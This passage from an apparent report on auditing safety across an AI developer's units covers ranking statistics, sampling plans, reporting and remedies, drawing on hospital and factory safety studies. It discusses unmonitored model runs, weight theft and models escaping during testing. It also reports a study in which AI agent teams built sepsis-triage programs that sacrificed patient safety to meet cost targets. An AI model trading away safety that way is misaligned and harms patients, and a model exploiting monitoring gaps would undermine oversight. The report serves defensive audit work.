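Shrinkage can change the order of units. If a three-person unit measures 20 points below average and a 30-person unit measures 10 below, the best estimates are 5.0 below for the small unit and 7.7 below for the large one, so the large unit ranks worse. According to *Development and validation of risk-adjusted quality indicators for the long-term outcome*, a study of sepsis care in German hospitals, earlier research found that shrunken rates predict a hospital's later results better than the usual unshrunken ones.

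Shrinkage has a serious drawback for finding weak units, though. It protects a small unit from unfair blame by assuming that it is probably much like the others, even when that unit really is terrible. The formula also assumes that all units come from the same bell curve, as did the earlier estimates of the worst unit's score.

*Invidious Comparisons* (Gu and Koenker, 2020) examines an alternative, ranking each unit by its chance of being among the worst. Suppose the ICC is 0.10 and the standard deviation across all staff answers is 20 points. A 100-person unit measured 6 points below average has a best estimate of 5.5 below, slightly worse than the three-person unit's 5.0. But it has only about an 8% chance of truly being in the worst tenth of units, compared with 29% for the three-person unit, because the small unit's true score is much less certain. An auditor should probably visit the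 small unit next, but shouldn't publicly criticize either unit on this evidence.

### How far to trust a ranking

Even the best selection method is unreliable when scores are noisy. Gu and Koenker found that when measurement error is about as large as the real differences, an individual picked for the top 10% may have little better than even odds of belonging there. This holds even if the selection rule is based on complete knowledge of how the scores vary. A survey with ten respondents per unit and an ICC of 0.10 has about this much error. If an auditor used such a survey to name the worst four of 40 units, about two would probably be wrong.

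Hospital researchers use *rankability* to mean the share of the differences between hospitals that isn't due to chance. When units are the same size, it equals the shrinkage weight. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Quality Indicators*, a study of Dutch breast cancer care, counts rankability below 50% as low and above 75% as high. At an ICC of 0.10, an auditor would need more than 27 respondents per unit to get above 75%, and many teams don't have 27 people. An auditor who instead checks records of 200 runs per unit would get about 96%, if the ICC for runs is also 0.10.

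Glance, Nerenz and colleagues (2021), in *Reproducibility of Hospital Rankings Based on Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, compared American hospitals' results on 28 measures in two overlapping periods, 2014 to 2017 and 2015 to 2018. Most of the measures met the usual standard for reliability. On the median measure, 70% of hospitals moved to a different tenth of the ranking. Only 3.8% changed category when hospitals were classed as unusually good, average or unusually bad.

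The 3.8% is weak evidence of stability because about 96% of hospitals were in the average category, so few could have changed. If about as many hospitals entered the two extreme categories as left them, nearly half of the hospitals that started in an extreme category left it. A label such as "unusually bad" may therefore be almost as unstable as an exact rank.

Units may still differ despite these problems. Marshall and Spiegelhalter, in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, found substantial differences in live birth rates among 52 British clinics, but great uncertainty about each clinic's rank. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996), in *League Tables and Their Limitations*, compared schools' exam results after adjusting for pupils' earlier results, and about two-thirds of pairs of schools were too close to tell apart. They concluded that rankings can help pick out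 extreme schools for further study but can't support a definitive judgment on any one school. It seems right to use rankings of units in the same way, to choose which ones to study further.

### A plan for 40 units

Suppose a developer has 40 units. Six can copy model weights or give models internet access, four are contractors, and 30 do less dangerous work. The auditor has a complete list of the units and plans four checks for one quarter.

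| Check | Units | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Automated search of logs for required monitoring | All 40 | Every run |
| Reading individual items, such as environments and test setups | All 40 | 299 items in each of the six dangerous units and four contractors, 59 in each of the others |
| Visits with interviews and unannounced drills | 15 | The six dangerous units, the four contractors and five others chosen at random |
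| Staff survey | All 40 | Everyone, with shrunken scores |

A sample of 299 items gives a 95% chance of finding at least one case of a fault that affects 1% of items. For a fault that affects 5%, 59 items are enough. If a unit has fewer items than the required sample, the auditor reads them all. The plan involves reading up to 4,760 items, which would take one person about 400 hours, or ten weeks, at five minutes per item. The auditor also plants some faults to check that the readers can recognize them.

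Suppose that, according to the logs, one contractor left 60 of its 400 runs unmonitored, while every other unit left fewer than 1% unmonitored. Suppose also that the readers find five faulty items out of 59 in one of the 30 less dangerous units and none in any other unit, and that a team of three has the lowest survey score, 20 points below average.

The auditor can say that the contractor left 15% of its logged runs unmonitored and was far worse than the other units on this rule. These findings have no sampling error because the search covered every logged run. Calling this a local departure would also require evidence that the rule clearly applied to the contractor.

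The unit with five faulty items has an estimated fault rate of 8.5%, and the true rate is probably between 3% and 19%. The auditor can also fairly call this unit worse than the other 29 less dangerous units. If all 30 had the same rate and the faults were independent, all five faults would fall in one unit only about once in 800,000 times. But the finding is much weaker if somebody made one mistake and copied it into five items, so the auditor should check for that first.

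If the readers found no faults in a unit, its fault rate is probably below 1% for the dangerous units and contractors, and below 5% for the others. The sample provides almost no evidence about rarer faults. If a fault affects 0.01% of one unit's items, reading 59 items has about a 0.6% chance of finding it.

The readers found five faults in 4,760 items, a rate of 0.1%. They read far more items from the dangerous units and contractors than from the rest, so it would be wrong to announce 0.1% as the company-wide fault rate. The auditor would first have to weight each unit's rate by how much work the unit does.

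The auditor also cannot say that the company has no other weak units. Staff in one of the 30 less dangerous units might habitually dismiss alerts, and this habit might show up only in interviews and drills. If the auditor visits five of those 30 units, the chance of finding the weak one is about 17%.

The survey doesn't justify calling the team of three weak, since the best estimate puts it only 5 points below average. But the survey also doesn't show that the team is safe, so the auditor should add it to the visits if it isn't already included.

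Finally, the auditor shouldn't call the contractor the company's weakest unit just because it was the worst at monitoring its runs. A different unit could be the worst at guarding the weights, and the risk of theft would depend on that unit.

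## Reporting the spread and correcting weak units

An audit report that gives only a company-wide average can be accurate and still hide the unit most likely to cause harm. Hospital infection rates show how misleading an average can be. In *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006) studied infections caused by catheters, tubes placed in large veins, in Michigan intensive care units. At the start, the mean rate was 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use, but the median unit had a rate of 2.7, and about three-quarters of units were at 4.8 or below. If the mean counts every unit equally, the worst quarter of units accounted for at least 74% of it. Some of those high rates were probably due to chance, because a single infection in a unit with 250 catheter-days gives a rate of 4.

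### What the report should state

Brundage and colleagues say that any audit report on an AI developer should describe its scope, including anything the auditor left out and why, for example because access was refused. The report should also state the level of assurance, the conclusions and any reservations, the reasoning, and recommendations for fixing problems.

For each rule, a comparison of units should also give the median, worst and second-worst results. Together, these show whether the company has one bad unit or many mediocre ones, which a standard deviation doesn't. The report should also describe what harm the worst unit could do, list the units the auditor didn't examine, and give a separate confidence level for each claim.

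Here is a short model finding for the invented developer with 40 units, one of which is a contractor that left many runs unmonitored:

> Between July 1 and September 30, 2026, 84 of the developer's 12,000 logged runs (0.7%) had no monitoring. Unit C, a contractor that tests models with internet access, accounted for 60 of them. It left 15% of its runs unmonitored, compared with 0.8% at the next-worst unit and 0.1% at the median unit. We have high confidence in these figures because we checked every logged run in all 40 units. The monitoring rule explicitly covered contractors, and Unit C had confirmed receiving it, so we classify this as a local departure, with moderate confidence. We found no resulting harm, but unmonitored runs leave few records. We interviewed staff and ran drills in only 15 units, so we don't know how staff in the other 25 respond to alerts. This finding lapses on March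 31, 2027, or sooner if the developer changes its monitoring system.

The last sentence follows Brundage and colleagues' recommendation that findings include the conditions under which they hold, and that they expire when those conditions change.

### Who should see the names

Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the board, the relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators. Other employees could get a lightly redacted version, and the public could get a summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions. They also think the company should be able to correct factual errors in a draft, with its objections kept on record.

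The full version should name the units. The head of each unit should see its results before the board does, since that person is the most likely to spot a mistake. Versions for everyone else can use labels such as "Unit C", which would help a thief less than names would. The public version should still include the worst unit's figures, or readers will see only an average. It may also need to describe that unit more vaguely if the details would identify it, for example if only one contractor tests models with internet access.

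Weak contractors are a special case because several developers may use the same one. Four developers used Irregular for their cybersecurity tests, so a serious fault in its work found by one developer's auditor could have mattered to the other three. An auditor could ask in advance for permission to warn a contractor's other customers in confidence.

### Comparing four remedies

The developer can raise the weak unit's standards, take away its access to hazardous work, add a central check, or build the rule into a shared tool so that no unit can skip it. The table shows the effect of each remedy on the uneven company described earlier, where 19 units have a 0.1% chance of a serious failure in a year and one has an 8.1% chance. These results depend on three assumptions: the weak unit can match the others, the central check catches 90% of every unit's failures, and the shared tool prevents all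 the units' own failures but has a serious fault, affecting all 20 units, in 1% of years.

| Remedy | Chance of at least one harmful failure in a year | Chance that a thief who knows the weakest point succeeds in one attempt | Expected number of harmful unit failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8% | 8.1% | 0.10 |
| Raise the weak unit | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| Remove its access | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.02 |
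| Add a central check | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.01 |
| Build the rule into a shared tool | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.20 |

Raising the weak unit's standards works well under the sum rule if that unit accounts for most of the hazard. Under the weakest-link rule, it helps only until the second-worst unit becomes the weakest. If the second-worst unit had a 5% chance of failure, the thief's chance of success would fall only from 8.1% to 5%. Raising standards can also take months.

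Removing a unit's access is much quicker, and it works particularly well against theft because weights can't be stolen from a unit that has no copy. But another unit may have to take over the work, and it may be less skilled at it. Units that expect to lose access whenever they admit a problem also have a reason to hide problems.

A central check is suited to harms that can occur only after an approval step, such as the release of a dangerous model, but not to escapes during testing. It also works only if it covers the weak unit.

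A shared tool gives every unit the same minimum protection, which Varian's analysis supports under the weakest-link rule. It also suits a company whose units are all equally mediocre, with no single unit to fix. However, it can turn many local departures into one shared defect. In the table, the chance of any failure falls from 9.8% to 1.0%, but the expected number of failures doubles because a fault in the tool affects every unit at once.

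Whether the tool is worth using depends on the harm. It is well worth using against theft of the weights, because 20 unguarded copies are hardly worse than one. But it would make things worse for small leaks of customer data, where the damage adds up.

The developer can reduce this problem by installing each update in two units first. If staff notice half of the faults there before they reach the other 18 units, the expected number of failures drops from 0.20 to 0.11. A separate scan, like the one OpenAI ran on its past training runs, could catch more faults, provided it doesn't rely on the same code as the tool.

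None of the four remedies is enough unless someone has first written a rule and named an owner for it. When the weak unit has broken a clear rule, the developer would usually do best to restrict its access immediately and then work on the slower remedies.

### Trials of feedback to supervisors

Zohar and Luria traced differences between factory groups to their supervisors' discretion, so changing what a supervisor does may improve a weak unit. Zohar (2002) tested this in *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* by repeatedly asking workers about their recent dealings with their supervisor. Each week, supervisors learned how often those dealings had concerned safety. Their managers saw the same figures and used them to communicate that safety was a high priority.

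Zohar and Luria (2003) report in *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior* that the share of supervisors' dealings with workers that concerned safety rose from 9% to an average of 58%. Minor injuries fell significantly in the 18 groups whose supervisors got feedback and stayed the same in 18 control groups.

Zohar and Polachek (2014) later tested a cheaper version in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*. They randomly divided 26 teams at a heavy manufacturing company into two equal groups. Supervisors in one group had two private feedback sessions, six weeks apart, with graduate students who had trained for about an hour. Two outside safety consultants, who didn't know which teams were in which group, scored every team on a ten-point scale before and after. The average rose from 6.0 to 7.8 in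 the feedback group and fell from 6.2 to 6.1 in the control group.

The trial has some minor flaws. One supervisor refused to take part and swapped groups with another. The paper reports average scores of about 0.8 for messages about teamwork on a scale that starts at 1, so at least one of its tables or descriptions is wrong. But the consultants' scores don't depend on that scale.

The share of variation in safety climate due to differences between teams rose from 14% to 20% during this trial. Zohar and Polachek attribute this to closer agreement within teams, but giving feedback to only half the teams probably contributed too. The average improved and the control group got no worse, but someone who looked only at the spread might have concluded that the feedback had failed.

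Neither trial picked out the worst supervisors, so it isn't clear how well feedback works on them. A developer that tries it on its worst units will see some improvement by chance, because the lowest scores are partly bad luck. To test a remedy, the developer could choose several weak units, randomly pick which get it first, and compare them with those still waiting.

### Catheter infections in Michigan and England

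The Michigan program, Keystone, combined several remedies. Pronovost and colleagues asked units to follow five procedures, including washing hands and cleaning the patient's skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine. Each unit got a checklist and a cart with all the supplies they needed. The cart worked much like a shared tool, because it made the right supplies the easiest ones to use. In nonemergencies, staff stopped any colleague who skipped a step. The researchers also wrote to hospital chief executives asking them to stock chlorhexidine. At the start, 19% of the hospitals included it in their catheter kits, and six weeks after the letter, 64% kept it in the carts.

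Across 103 Michigan units, the median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to zero within three months, and the mean fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The study had no control group, 48 of the units supplied no baseline data, and the researchers didn't test the parts of the program separately. A later trial randomly assigned 35 hospitals to start the program earlier or later. Infections fell from 4.48 to 1.33 per 1,000 catheter-days in the early group and from 2.71 to 2.16 in the late group, so the program probably caused at least part of the improvement in Michigan.

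England tried to repeat the result between 2009 and 2011. *'Matching Michigan'* (Bion, Richardson and Hibbert, 2013) evaluated the attempt in 223 units. The final rate in adult units was 1.48, about the same as in Michigan. But units still waiting to join were improving just as fast as those already in the program, so the program may have added little. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* reports a 60% fall in adult units and substantial variation in how units detected and reported infections.

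For *Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013), Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 English units and interviewed 98 staff. Of the 17 units in the program, one changed radically, five built on what they were already doing, and 11 changed little. The procedures had been government policy since 2007, so many staff thought they had already solved the problem. Some saw the program as another order from above and suspected that officials would use the data to shame them. Only two of the 17 units consistently used the checklist while inserting a catheter.

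In the unit that changed most, staff discovered that their infection rate was much higher than they had thought. A senior doctor then had nurses watch every insertion, including those by senior doctors, and interrupt if anyone broke the rules. Other units dismissed high rates as bad data. Most staff, in good and bad units, believed that their own practice was typical, partly because they rarely met staff from elsewhere. A weak team at an AI developer could easily make the same mistake of thinking its practice is typical. Showing it the median team's figures next to its own might help, if it trusts the data.

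### Naming a safety lead for a team of AI agents

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested remedies for units made up of AI agents. In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient, which was impossible with the data provided. In another task, agents built a news recommender and had to choose between avoiding misinformation and attracting views.

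A single agent usually favored safety more than a team did. Each team had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. The table shows how much safer each arrangement was than an ordinary team, averaged over five Claude models, with roughly 30 runs of each model in each arrangement.

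| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught, in percentage points | Recommendations free of misinformation, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with a written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |

The safety lead was one of the coders, responsible for the whole system and authorized to change anyone's files. Having a lead made a large difference on the sepsis task but almost none on the recommender unless the manager also wrote a safety specification. The group chat had inconsistent effects. On the sepsis task, it helped Mythos Preview by 54 points but made Claude Opus 4.6 slightly worse. Having agents critique each other's work didn't reliably help, even when their instructions told them to look for safety problems.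 Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't reliably help either.

Srinivasan and colleagues think responsibility is weakened when work is split across a team. Agents that built only one part of a program were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix harm when they saw it. Statistically, these behaviors account for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the recommender task. The AI model that classified the agents' behavior had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased it, although it had to support each judgment with a quotation.

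The safer teams also gave up more savings or views, because the tasks made them trade these against safety. The results therefore show that a lead can change a team's priorities, but not that it makes the team better at its work. Although they come only from Claude models, they are the most direct evidence here for an AI developer that runs fleets of agents, and they suggest giving each fleet one named safety owner and a written standard.

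### The case against making units alike

Units face different hazards, so identical practice would waste effort in some and leave others exposed. This is a good reason not to give every unit the same checklist, but an auditor can still compare units by combining shared items with unit-specific ones. Zohar and Luria did this in their trials, with checklists of up to seven items. Company-wide items allowed comparisons between units, and department-specific items tracked each department's progress over time.

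Another objection to making every unit work the same way is that people on the spot notice problems that the rules miss. The State Department caught the intrusion into its Microsoft email with an alert its own staff had written. In England, Dixon-Woods and colleagues found many units adopting specially coated catheters and other methods that weren't part of the program. Some doctors also resisted the program's advice to wear hats and masks because they thought the evidence was poor. Enforcing uniformity could stop this kind of improvement, and high-reliability organizations give their staff room to act for a similar reason.

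A minimum standard mostly avoids this problem, since units can do more than it requires. The Keystone units had to adopt standard measures, but *Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement* reports that they could choose the order and adapt details such as the format of the tools. A minimum can still do harm if it requires something useless, so units need a quick way to challenge it and get a written answer.

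Rankings may also discourage honest reporting. Some English staff feared public shaming, and one nurse said executives' demands for missing infection data led to box-ticking. But ranking doesn't always backfire. At an oil refinery with 13 supervisors, managers told each supervisor every two weeks how they compared with the others. Zohar and Luria found that the share of conversations about safety rose from about 35% to 70% in the refining section and from 25% to 65% in distribution, and kept rising after the feedback ended. These figures had no control group, so other changes may have contributed.

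At the refinery, workers filled in anonymous forms and trained observers recorded how safely the workers behaved, so the data didn't come from supervisors. Similarly, Keystone had infection-control staff from outside the units report infections, but the English program let each unit decide how to collect its own data. A developer could rank units on logs and drills, which the units can't easily alter, and leave near-miss reports out of the ranking.

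The objection about priorities is harder to answer. Suppose one unit has a 10% chance each year of a failure that would cost $1 million, and another has a 1% chance each year of a failure that would cost $1 billion. The first unit is ten times as likely to fail, but its expected loss is $100,000 a year, compared with $10 million for the second. Halving the second unit's risk would reduce expected losses by $5 million a year, 50 times as much as eliminating the first unit's risk.

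A developer should therefore spend its effort where it will prevent the most harm, which is often not the unit with the worst score. But nobody can accurately estimate how much harm a rare catastrophe would do, and managers could use a low estimate to excuse a unit they would rather not confront. The developer can limit this by setting a minimum standard for each hazard before anyone sees the results. It can then direct any remaining effort to the most dangerous units, including those that already pass.
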